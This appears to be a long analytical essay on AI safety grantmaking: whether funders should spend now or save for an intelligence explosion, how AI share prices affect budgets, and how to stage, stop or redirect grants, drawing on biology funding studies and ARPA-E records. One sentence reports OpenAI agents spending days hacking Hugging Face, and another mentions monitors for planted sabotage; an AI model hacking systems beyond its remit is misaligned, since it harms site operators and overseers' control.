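The model's assumptions about money became outdated fastest. Cook estimated the wealth behind effective altruism, the movement that then supplied most of the field's donors, at $32.3 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, accounted for $17 billion of that. FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after publication, wiping out more than half of the capital that the model had assumed would grow smoothly by 20% a year.

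Two quite different models both imply that a funder should spend faster when advanced AI is expected sooner. That conclusion remains useful even though the models give different spending rates. The rates differ mostly because the models use different values for leftover money.

### The argument for saving

In July 2026, Will MacAskill argued that large donors should keep most of their money for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* summarises his conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson about this argument.

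His argument starts from investment returns. He thinks a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because markets haven't priced it in. With a tenfold return, saving would do more good than spending now if each dollar available later were, on average, more than a tenth as useful as a dollar today, counting the cases where the money came too late.

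MacAskill also denies that AGI is a deadline for spending. Organisations are hard to expand today because they have to find and train good people. Once AI can replace human researchers, a donor could buy large amounts of research directly and focus it on neglected problems, including interpretability. Prices would also shift as AI made intellectual work cheaper, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains for a while.

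Carol N (2026) replied to MacAskill on behalf of Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. She had seen a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's figure was 30% to 50%.

Over the three years and five months that were left, and ignoring investment growth, the 5% in MacAskill's draft comes to about 1.5% of the remaining money a year, and Manifund's 30% to 50% comes to between 10% and 18%. So Manifund's rate is near the middle of Cook and Corlouer's table. The rate in MacAskill's draft is below every figure in the table, and below the 3% that Cook and Corlouer criticised in 2022.

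The two sides are closer in practice than these figures suggest. MacAskill would still fund the best opportunities available now, which he estimates at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thinks grants that make later giving more effective will often be better than saving or ordinary grants. Carol N agrees, but thinks most ordinary grants already have this effect, because they help new organisations get started and show funders what works.

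MacAskill has doubts about waiting. New donors might crowd out the saved money, and a richer world might have fewer good opportunities. Donors' values might change while they wait, so he considers ways to bind them, such as handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. His most serious worry is that large-scale philanthropy might depend on step-by-step learning from experience that no amount of AI labour can speed up.

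The disagreement matters much more to someone deciding when to give away $10 billion than to a fund with $100 million. The smaller fund could give away all its money and still stay within the hundreds of millions of dollars a year that MacAskill would spend anyway.

### Whether AI labour can replace research organisations

The value of saved money depends heavily on what it can buy when AI is doing most of the research. Cook and Corlouer considered a related case, where a funder learns that AGI is about six months away and spends part of its remaining money in a hurry. They expected very poor returns in that period, with a doubling of the money adding only about 3.5% to the research, compared with 23% in normal times. They thought the useful work would happen inside AI companies, behind strict security, and that only a few people would have the access and skill to do it.

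MacAskill expects nearly the opposite. Evidence from 2026 supports him on research whose answers can be checked, including some alignment theory. But AI failed to design useful evaluations for METR, which suggests that a funder can't yet use it to replace a team whose main contribution is knowing what to test.

The AI labour also has to be for sale. During an intelligence explosion, the companies with the best AI researchers would have strong reasons to use them for their own work. A foundation might be able to buy only older models, or have to pay a very high price for the newest. MacAskill's bargains require a company to sell its best AI labour for less than that labour is worth to the company, perhaps because of a rule or a prior agreement. Funders who want to rely on this could try to negotiate access before they need it.

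Money also can't quickly buy an organisation that others trust. Carol N lists things that take time whatever the budget: working out what to do, building trust among staff and gaining legitimacy outside. An independent auditor founded during an intelligence explosion might have excellent AI systems but find no company willing to give it access.

Coefficient Giving's recent choices fit this view. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet. It would have less reason to do this if it expected AI labour to make such organisations unnecessary within two or three years.

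A shortage of grantmakers can also be a reason to keep money for a while. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. If they distributed the roughly $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, each would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million. A funder that can't judge its next grant properly this year, but will have two more staff next year, should expect a relative effectiveness well above 0.9. It should spend some of the money now on hiring them.

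A funder can also test MacAskill's assumption cheaply by offering established research groups a choice between money for two more researchers and the same amount for AI systems. If good groups start to choose the AI systems and get more done, saved money will probably buy more research in the future than Cook and Corlouer assumed.

### Whether new donors will crowd out saved money

Carol N thinks philanthropic money will grow faster than any donor's investments. Staff and early investors at AI companies have promised to give away large sums that they can't yet spend. This money is already in AI shares, so the new donors will also earn whatever return a patient donor earns.

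Her example is a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of the field's funding. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that was due to come from new donors will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. The donor would then supply about 1% of the total.

If a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the funding, waiting has made it fifty times smaller. But that assumption is harsh. With square-root returns, the loss is much smaller, and it can turn into a gain if less new money arrives:

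| | Donor gives | Others give | Donor's share | Added result with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% | 0.41 |
| Later, with $100 billion of new money before growth | $10 billion | $1,000 billion | 1% | 0.16 |
| Later, with $5 billion of new money before growth | $10 billion | $50 billion | 17% | 0.67 |

With Carol N's $100 billion, giving now is about 2.6 times as good as waiting. That advantage would disappear if AI labour made the same total spending 2.6 times as productive later. With $5 billion of new money, waiting is better even without help from AI labour.

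So the donor has to estimate how much new money will go to the same work. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers every cause, including universities and hospitals, and it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. For AI safety alone, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* mentions a possible $5 billion a year, about as much as donors had given the field in total up to mid-2026.

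The table's last row is therefore the more realistic one for alignment research, unless AI safety becomes a much more popular cause among the newly rich. New donors will find it easiest to support well-known organisations with a track record. An unusual project without one will still need early funding, and may attract the new donors later if it has results to show them. A small fund can therefore expect crowding out to hurt most if it saves its money for well-known organisations.

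### Whether people will still be directing events

Carol N also objects that MacAskill's plan takes effect when people may already have lost control. He suggests that a donor could let an aligned AI run a foundation. She writes that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like "we're just letting ...".

Mowshowitz, whom a commenter quotes beneath her post, argues more bluntly that by the time the saved money is available, humanity will either have lost or be winning and have plenty of funding. Either way, the moments when money mattered most will have passed. He adds that investing in AI companies may speed up the development that worries the donor.

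Carol N's answer to the commenter explains much of the disagreement. MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. Someone with that view has more reason to save, because many of the choices that separate a good future from a mediocre one may come during the intelligence explosion or later. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) returned to the subject in October with a conversation about challenges beyond AI takeover.

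An alignment fund has a narrower purpose. Once AI systems are in control, or people have learned to align them reliably, another dollar of alignment research achieves little. Even if its trustees agree with MacAskill about philanthropy in general, the fund should therefore place a low value on money it still holds after arrival, perhaps less than the one-quarter that would justify keeping it in the earlier example.

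The exception is a short period in which AI does most alignment research and people still decide what to do with the results. That period could be the most productive in the field's history, and a fund that had already spent all its money couldn't support that work. A small reserve may be enough. Under Cook and Corlouer's assumption about returns in the final months, $1 million would buy 89% as much research as $10 million. Under MacAskill's assumptions, a larger reserve would be worthwhile, but the fund would still need to spend it within months, so it should decide in advance whom to pay and for what.

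### Budgets that depend on AI companies

Much of the wealth that new donors are expected to give away is in Anthropic shares, which began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares rose a further 17% after the listing (The Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*).

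Little of the new donors' wealth has become cash yet. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders were selling fewer than 24 million of the 980 million shares on offer, for about $2 billion. Nearly all the rest of the $81 billion went to the company. Employees usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell, and some will then take time to decide where to give. OpenAI hasn't listed yet. Bao Yilong (2026) reported in September on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that it was aiming for 2027. A funder that holds back from a good project because new donors are coming may have to wait for much of the time it has left.

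The price could also fall. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude's estimate was 10% and that their own would have been higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth in AI, in addition to the more obvious cases of company staff and the OpenAI Foundation. In *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (The News International, 2026), wealth advisers said that clients at these companies ask in nearly every meeting what a bubble would do to their money, and that many are diversifying.

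If AI progress slowed sharply, AI companies' shares would probably drop and timelines would lengthen. Funders would then want to pay for more theory and training just as their budgets shrank.

Suppose the example fund keeps $40 million in AI shares, intending to start Project B, the theory programme, if arrival turns out to be further away. If the shares fell 80% in that case, the fund would have $8 million left and couldn't start Project B, which needs at least $35 million. If the fund wants B in that case, it should pay for B now or keep the money in something that doesn't depend on AI. Such an investment may be hard to find. Anthropic employees have told one of the people Chen consulted that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy.

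According to another comment Chen collected, a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth much less if AI had slowed. The work would be less urgent, but other funders would also have less money. If the whole field's budget fell by 80%, square-root returns would make each remaining dollar about 2.2 times as productive, which would offset some of the lost urgency. A crash could also happen without a slowdown. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. Funders would then lose much of their money while arrival stayed as close as before.

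The link between share prices and timelines also changes the one-year rule. The rule should count investment growth only in the cases where there is still time to use the money. Suppose AI shares triple if arrival comes within the year, which has a 20% chance, and otherwise grow by 25%. The average growth of 60%, which seemed to justify keeping the dollar, includes gains that come too late to use. In the remaining cases the product is 1.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.9, which is below 1, so the funder should spend the dollar.

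The same link is an advantage for a donor who agrees with MacAskill, since AI shares pay out most during the intelligence explosion, when he thinks money will do the most good. In this example, keeping the dollar is worthwhile if a dollar after arrival is worth more than a sixth of a dollar today. An alignment fund that puts the value lower should hold fewer AI shares than its forecast of AI progress alone would suggest. A donor whose shares are still locked up may be able to borrow against them, or ask another funder to pay for an urgent project now in return for help with a later one.

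## Writing grants that can be stopped, redirected or enlarged

A funder can pay for the first part of a project now and decide about the rest later, so it can still respond if forecasts change in the meantime. The drawback is that researchers who may lose their funding in a year will plan differently from those with secure funding, and some good ones won't join at all.

### The terms a funder can choose

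The length of a grant determines how soon the funder can next decide whether to stop, continue or increase funding. The funder should make that decision several months before the money runs out, because staff who have heard nothing by the last month will already be looking for other jobs.

A funder can also divide a grant into tranches and release each one only when the grantee has met a stated condition. If it instead promises instalments on fixed dates, it earns some interest on the money it still holds but has no more right to change its mind than if it had paid everything on the first day.

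A go/no-go milestone is a target that the funder and grantee agree on in advance, and missing it can end the project. For Project A, the example fund might ask for a monitor, by month nine, that catches 90% of planted sabotage attempts and raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary tasks.

Wind-down money pays salaries for a while after a funder stops a grant. This is easier on the staff, and it also makes the funder more likely to stop when it should, because a grantmaker who would otherwise be putting a dozen people out of work next month will look hard for a reason to continue.

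The funder also decides how freely the grantee can change its plan. A project grant pays for the work in the proposal, while general support pays for whatever the organisation thinks best. Researchers usually know before their funder when an approach has failed or a new AI model has made it pointless. With general support they can redirect the work within days, but the funder has to trust that they will.

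### What staging is worth

Suppose the example fund is considering another theory grant, smaller than Project B, for $20 million. It sees a 40% chance of a result worth $60 million, meaning it would have paid that much for it, and a 60% chance of a result worth $5 million. The expected value is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 5 = $27 million, so paying at once has an expected net gain of $7 million.

The fund could instead pay $5 million for the first year and the other $15 million only if a review is favourable. Assume for now that the review always predicts the outcome correctly, and that an abandoned project is worth nothing. In millions of dollars:

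| | Good outcome (40%) | Poor outcome (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $20M at once | 60 − 20 = 40 | 5 − 20 = −15 | 7 |
| Pay $5M, then $15M after a favourable review | 60 − 20 = 40 | −5 | 13 |

Staging gains $6 million because the fund no longer spends $15 million to get something worth $5 million.

No real review is that accurate. If the reviewers are right with probability *a*, whichever outcome is coming, the staged grant nets (24*a* − 11) million dollars. That is $10.6 million at 90% accuracy, $7 million at 75%, the same as paying at once, and $1 million at 50%, which is no better than chance.

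Reviewers should lean towards continuing projects, because stopping a good one saves $15 million but loses a result worth $60 million, while continuing a bad one wastes $10 million. A lenient review that never stops a good project and stops only half of the bad ones nets $10 million. A strict review that stops every bad project but also half of the good ones nets $4 million. At the time of the review, the remaining $15 million is worth spending if the chance of a good outcome is above about 18%.

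That threshold also helps funders respond to new forecasts. A forecast that rules out starting a project may not justify stopping the same project a year in. Suppose that during the first year a report like METR's lowers the estimated chance of a good outcome from 40% to 20%, because the theory may come too late. A new $20 million grant on those odds would lose $4 million on average. But the fund has already spent $5 million, and the other $15 million would buy an expected $16 million of value, so it should continue, though only narrowly.

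Job insecurity reduces the benefit of staging. A theorist with a permanent post may not leave it for one year of certain funding, and those who do may choose a question they can answer before the review. If the good outcome is worth *V* million dollars under staged terms, the staged grant's net value is 0.4 × (*V* − 20) − 3 million dollars. That falls to $7 million when *V* is 45, so even with a perfect review, staging loses its advantage if insecurity cuts the value of the good outcome from $60 million to below $45 million. With a review that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is $50 million.

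Wind-down money can reduce the insecurity and may pay for itself. Suppose the fund gives a stopped group $3 million to write up its partial results and the approaches it has ruled out. If this preserves the $5 million of value, a poor outcome costs the fund a net $3 million instead of $5 million, and the staged grant nets $14.2 million.

Reviews also take up grantmakers' time. By Hazell's estimate of the number of grantmakers, each would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million this year, so a two-week review delays between $1.2 million and $2.4 million of other grants. That delay is worth accepting for a gain of $6 million. For a $2 million grant with the same odds, staging would gain only $0.6 million, and the fund would do better to pay the full amount upfront.

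### What long, secure funding did for biologists

The size of the insecurity effect is the hardest thing to estimate, and the best evidence on it comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared scientists under two kinds of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government agency for medical research, typically funds a defined project for three to five years and doesn't easily forgive failure when the grant comes up for renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, chooses "people, not projects". Its investigators usually get five years of funding at a time and can change direction when they like. If the institute decides not to renew their funding, it still supports them for another two years.

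The institute appoints people who are already very successful, so comparing them with average scientists would prove little. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. They estimated each person's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, type of laboratory, sex and career age. After dropping 49 people with no counterpart in the other group, they gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled future investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date.

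The Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than they would have if they had followed the same path as the comparison group. The increase was larger for highly cited work, at 55% for papers among the most cited 5% in the life sciences and 97% for those among the top 1%. They also published about 35% more flops, meaning papers that attracted fewer citations than anything they had published before. The figure for flops comes from a simpler comparison than the others, but if the institute had merely picked the most talented people, one wouldn't expect them to produce more flops.

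If the funding terms caused the whole difference, scientists on NIH terms produced 28% fewer papers and 49% fewer top papers than they would have on Howard Hughes terms. Both losses are larger than the 25% loss that was enough to make staging pointless in the $20 million example.

That reading of the study is doubtful for several reasons. The institute also gave its investigators larger budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than the NIH scientists. The investigators also got detailed criticism from leading researchers, which NIH grantees mostly didn't. The appointments weren't random, and Azoulay and colleagues accept that the judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The study also can't separate the effect of a longer term from the effect of freedom to change projects, which a staged grant can offer too.

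The Howard Hughes programme is itself a form of staged funding. The institute ended about 15% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's publications had no detectable effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second. The study is therefore evidence against short stages and strict early reviews, but hardly evidence against staged funding in general.

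The timing of the gains supports the same reading. The two groups' output was about equal for the first three years after appointment, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. Reviewers who counted papers after one year would have learned almost nothing. In the example, that would make the net value about $1 million instead of $13 million.

But the study's evidence for long, secure funding is mostly relevant to middle and late arrival, because a benefit that takes five years to appear would come too late if powerful AI arrived in 2028. Even with early arrival, secure funding may help a new group to recruit, since people decide whether to join before the research happens.

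### Why a promise to tolerate failure has to be firm

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives a theoretical reason for these results. In its model, a person can use a method known to work fairly well or try a new one that may be better. New methods often fail at first, so if early failure costs people their jobs, they will stick to the known method even when the funder would prefer them to experiment. The best contract therefore tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for later success. It also gives timely feedback, so that people don't spend too long on a bad idea. In a laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, subjects explored more when the pay scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded later success.

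After an experiment fails, a funder that has kept its options open can move the money to where it might well do more good. But researchers who expect this will avoid the experiment. A promise to keep funding them after a failure works only if the funder keeps it even when moving the money would be the better choice at the time.

In 1980 Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells (gene targeting), had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded him and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, had strong results within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. By his own account, his NIH funding would have ended if he hadn't got good data in time. A strict review after one year might have ended the project, though we can't tell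 from one success how many similar gambles failed.

### Which alignment projects resemble the biologists'

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review of the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, draws a practical distinction from Manso's work. Short contracts with strict rules for termination suit improvements to a known technology. The search for an entirely new one needs long horizons and tolerance of failure. (ARPA-E does some of both, and changes milestones and budgets while projects are running.)

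Project A, the monitoring tools, is mostly the first kind. Engineers know roughly how to build a monitor, and the fund can test it within months and would learn from a failed test. The fund loses little by stopping early, and the engineers can easily find other work.

Project B, the theory programme, is much closer to Capecchi's third project. Reviewers can't learn much if the theorists haven't proved a theorem after twelve months, and demanding one would encourage them to prove something easy. The Alignment Research Center's work on estimating the behaviour of neural networks is in between. A reviewer can check whether a method works on simple networks, but neither success nor failure there would settle whether the larger aim is achievable.

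Some ambitious research has a decisive test. For example, a funder of Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders could have set a milestone that detectors built with them be reliable on unfamiliar data. When the detectors mostly fell short, the funder would have had a reason to offer the team money for a different approach, without blaming the researchers for the result.

AI may also be making theory easier to judge quickly. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the best AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and theoretical answers can be checked in more ways than the results of research that only aims to raise a test score. If so, a one-year review of AI-assisted theory could be far more accurate than a one-year review of a biology laboratory in the 1990s. Resolution has an interest in making this claim, but recent AI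 proofs in mathematics make it plausible.

The fund can stop Project C, the training programme, between cohorts. It should always pay for the current cohort, since trainees who lose their places halfway have given up other jobs for nothing. Project D, the software that companies might build anyway, is the easiest to fund in stages. The fund can pay quarterly and stop if a frontier company releases an equivalent tool. This condition doesn't punish the researchers for taking risks, because it doesn't depend on their results.

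### Three large grants from 2026

Coefficient Giving's grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI come to about $300 million, and they leave it with very different powers.

| Grantee | Amount | Published length | Announced conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | None | $52M depends on hiring success and compute needs |
| Redwood Research | Over $70M | Two years | None |
| Epoch AI | $68M | Three years | None |

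Under the publicly announced terms, Coefficient has promised Resolution $108 million unconditionally and kept some discretion over the remaining third of the funding. The agreements may contain unannounced conditions.

That split makes sense for a new organisation. Resolution can offer its first recruits secure jobs, since the conditions affect only how far it grows, and Coefficient avoids giving a young group more money than it can use. Good theorists have other offers, so their decisions to join are some evidence about the research. But if Resolution hired thirty excellent theorists and they discovered nothing useful, the hiring condition would still count in favour of paying. If Coefficient concluded from a new forecast that rigorous theory would come too late, it would still owe the $108 million.

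The compute condition may indirectly tie the extra money to AI progress. Resolution plans to spend much of its computing budget on AI systems that reason about theory alongside its staff. As those systems improve, Resolution will be able to put more of them to good use, which will strengthen its claim to the extra money. Resolution can also redirect a little money itself, because the base grant includes a small budget for funding good alignment research elsewhere.

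Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It has deliberately shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A funder that decides this quickly knows less when it signs, which makes a later review more valuable. But Coefficient is initially Resolution's only funder, so a decision not to continue could close the organisation. Resolution hopes to raise money from others once it has results, and Coefficient's freedom to stop funding it depends partly on whether it succeeds.

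Coefficient had in effect been funding Redwood and Epoch in stages for years. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it made four early general-support grants to Redwood totaling $9.42 million. Epoch AI lists a first grant of just under $2 million in June 2022, then others of $6.9 million, $4.1 million and $8.5 million in the springs of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Coefficient could have stopped after any of these grants. After several good experiences with a group, it would probably learn less from another yearly review, and a longer grant is a reasonable reward for the kind of long-term success that, according to Manso's theory, funders should pay for.

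Coefficient may be paying both grants in yearly parts. Epoch's list shows $22.7 million in October 2026, almost exactly a third of $68 million, and Stan put Redwood's grant at $36 million in September, about half of the two-year total. But unless the later payments have conditions, Coefficient won't be free to change the funding until the grants come up for renewal, around autumn 2028 for Redwood and a year later for Epoch.

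Both dates are later than when the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. If they are right, one will exist before Coefficient can reconsider either grant. Coefficient would most want to redirect the money then, but it would have to rely on the grantees to do so.

That may be good enough for these two organisations. Epoch's money is general support, and its staff follow AI progress for a living, so they are likely to notice a change before their funder does. Redwood has shown it can respond to events. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An organisation with a rigid two-year plan would have found it harder to spare him. General support is riskier with a group whose staff are attached to one method, because they may keep using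 it after the reason for it has gone.

### Conditions on growth, results and forecasts

Growth conditions like Resolution's are easy to check and leave existing staff secure. They suit a funder that believes in a team but doesn't know how large it can usefully become. But a grantee might hire weaker people to qualify for the money, so "hiring success" should mean more than headcount. Conditional money should also have an expiry date, because Coefficient presumably can't promise the $52 million to anyone else while Resolution might still claim it.

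Conditions on results give the funder much more power to stop a bad project, but they also encourage the caution that Manso describes. The funder can reduce this effect by asking for evidence of learning. After eighteen months, for example, it could reasonably ask a theory group for a written account of which approaches it tried, why some failed and what it would now do differently. This would allow a group that had pursued a bold idea to pass without positive results, while still letting the funder stop one that had drifted.

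A forecast condition would release or withhold money according to when powerful AI seems likely to arrive. Unlike a condition on results, it wouldn't penalise a risky experiment for failing. But the grantee would bear a risk it can't reduce, and may respond by choosing quick projects over slow ones. The condition would also be hard to word. A clause written in April 2026 about the AI Futures Project's median for the Automated Coder would have been difficult to apply in November, when the group changed its headline milestone to the Superhuman AI Researcher.

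Some forecast conditions would also create conflicts of interest. METR and the AI Futures Project both use Epoch's capability index, so a forecast condition in Epoch's grant would give Epoch a financial stake in its own data. Coefficient's newsletter essay on timelines largely defers to Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, a Coefficient grantee. A condition in Redwood's grant that depended on Coefficient's timelines would give him a similar stake in his own forecasts.

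A change in forecast is a better reason to offer a grantee new options than to cut its money automatically. For Project B, the example fund could pay for the first two years outright and hold a lenient review after eighteen months. If early arrival came to look much more likely before then, the theorists could immediately draw on a few million dollars to write up their unfinished work for AI researchers to continue. The fund should keep the rest of B's money in cash or something similarly safe, because a promise of later money gives researchers little security if it depends on the price of AI shares.

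## How ARPA-E and ARIA stop and redirect projects

Grant terms that let a funder stop a project accomplish little if nobody uses them. Two government agencies hire people partly to decide when to stop projects. ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, kept detailed records of how it altered and ended projects. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cancelled a large part of an AI safety programme in 2025 because AI was improving faster than it had expected. The example fund faces a very similar choice.

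### Directors with a free hand and a deadline

Both agencies copy DARPA, the US defence research agency founded in 1958. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes the "ARPA model" as a small agency with little hierarchy and very powerful programme directors. The directors are scientists and engineers who come from universities, companies or other parts of government for a fixed term, usually three years at ARPA-E and three to five at DARPA.

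A new ARPA-E director spends up to 18 months designing a programme around a technical target. One electricity storage programme, for example, only considered ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The director might then divide $30 million among ten teams. Outside experts score the proposals, but the director doesn't have to follow the scores. According to the National Academies, ARPA-E would have rejected 49% of the projects it chose if it had funded the highest scorers until the money ran out. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to pick the ones that reviewers disagreed about. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) found that the lower-scoring choices did as well as the others on short-term measures.

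A director who backs controversial ideas should expect more failures, and can limit the cost by ending them early. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the freedom to choose projects and the power to end them are more useful together, so a funder that copies only one may benefit less than it expects. They say that nobody has tested this.

The ARPA model seems to contradict the evidence from biology, where scientists who could change direction freely produced more highly cited work. Pierre Azoulay co-wrote both the biology paper and the ARPA paper. He and his co-authors on the ARPA paper answer that in an ARPA agency the director does much of the exploring. Researchers lose some freedom, but the director can drop one approach and move the money to another. The results depend heavily on the director's judgement, and directors usually leave before anyone knows whether their programmes worked.

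DARPA's fame is weak evidence for strict stopping rules. The agency emphasised go/no-go reviews in the mid-1970s and again in the 2000s, but in the 1960s, when it started the network that became the internet, it mostly funded good people and left them alone.

Azoulay and colleagues think the model works well when the mission is clear, the goals are measurable and the technology is young, but poorly for basic research. It would therefore fit the example fund's monitoring tools much better than its theory programme.

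The model also needs a lot of staff. ARPA-E had about 15 programme directors, supported by technical contractors and commercial advisers, for a budget of about $280 million a year, or $19 million per director. AI safety grantmakers each manage considerably more money, if Hazell's estimate of their numbers is right. An ARPA-E director with 20 projects holds 80 quarterly reviews a year, about one every three working days. Most alignment funders couldn't manage their whole portfolio this closely, though they could do it for a few large grants.

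### ARPA-E's red, yellow and green quarters

ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of a project at the start, to protect researchers in case Congress cuts the agency's future budget to zero. The agency still reviews the project and can end it early to avoid paying for a failure.

Each quarter the director rates every project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed go/no-go milestones and may not recover. In the National Academies' data, 55% of these quarterly ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red.

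When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why and what the team has learned. If the target was too ambitious, the director may lower it, move the date or drop it. If a team meets its targets easily, the director may make the later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The share with any altered milestone is probably higher, because ARPA-E's database didn't record changes to the target or date of an existing milestone. About 17% of projects had changes at least once a year.

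These reviews usually made projects longer and slightly more expensive. Projects were typically planned for two to three years and gained an average of half a year. Their budgets grew by an average of $0.2 million, on an average award of $2.3 million. An extra half year matters little for an energy technology that will take decades to reach the market, but it could be the most harmful change to an alignment project. If the example fund sees a 10% chance of arrival during those six months, extending Project A reduces the value of its tools by about a tenth. The fund should also allow for extensions when it estimates lead times, because a three-year project that runs like ARPA-E's will probably take longer.

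ARPA-E seldom ended a project early. It had started 471 projects by the end of 2015, of which 234 had ended, according to the National Academies. ARPA-E terminated 25 projects, which would be nearly 11% of those that had ended. The same chapter gives a rate of just under 6% because it counts 440 projects as "completed", but that count probably includes about 200 projects that were still running and might yet fail.

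The ratings also show how often a struggling project recovered:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red project had a 34% chance of leaving red by the next quarter. About 39% of ARPA-E's projects had at least one red quarter, so if ARPA-E had automatically ended projects after the first one, it would have stopped all of these, including many that were about to improve.

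Ending projects only after two red quarters in a row would have been less drastic, but still much harsher than what the directors did. About two-thirds of the 39% of projects would have stayed red for a second quarter, so the rule would have ended roughly a quarter of all projects. Some projects with several red quarters in a row later recovered and ran to the end of their term. A project can stall for reasons unrelated to the merit of its idea, and the National Academies give the example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a few months.

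But the 34% is probably too optimistic a guide to whether a red project deserves more money. The table includes only projects that continued into the next quarter. All but three of the terminated projects ended on red, so the directors had removed some of the worst cases. Most projects that left red reached only yellow. A project could also leave red because its director had lowered the target, and ARPA-E didn't systematically record why milestones changed.

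A fixed rule still protects directors from their own optimism and lets grantees know what to expect. The example fund could get much of this benefit if two red quarters required a decision about the project instead of automatically ending it. The grantmaker would have to write down why the project should continue, what would have to change and how much more it would cost.

### Whether stopping projects improved the results

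Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used ARPA-E's internal records to study these changes in more detail. Programme staff altered projects often, timelines most of all, and they responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. This makes sense if the main aim is to limit losses. But an alignment funder may gain more by enlarging its best project than by closing its worst, and a grantmaker who spends every review on problems can easily miss the chance. (ARPA-E didn't miss it entirely, since well-rated projects were more likely to have their budgets increased.)

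Projects that ARPA-E shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results than uncut projects that ended up about the same size. Goldstein and Kearney say their evidence suggests that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make public research funding more productive. The staff may well have been good at spotting weak projects, but the cuts could also have caused part of the difference. A team that expects three years of funding may plan to write most of its papers in the third, so if the funder cuts that year, the team looks unproductive even if its research was going well.

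We can't tell from ARPA-E's records whether stopping projects helped, because they don't show what those projects would have produced with their full budgets or what the agency achieved with the money it saved. The directors chose which projects to cut, partly based on conversations that weren't recorded in the database, so the projects they spared are not a fair comparison. The National Academies say that even linking milestone changes to later ratings would require a detailed record of the reasons for each change and some kind of control group.

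The studies of ARPA-E also overlap. Goldstein and Kearney analysed data for the National Academies' assessment as consultants, and all four people who wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* took part in that assessment. A funder that finds the same conclusion in several of these publications should treat them as one body of evidence, covering roughly the agency's first six years.

A funder could learn more from an experiment. When reviewers are evenly split on whether to stop a project, the funder could draw lots, then some years later compare the projects that continued with what it funded with the money from the stopped ones. The example fund has too few projects to learn much this way, but several large funders working together might have enough.

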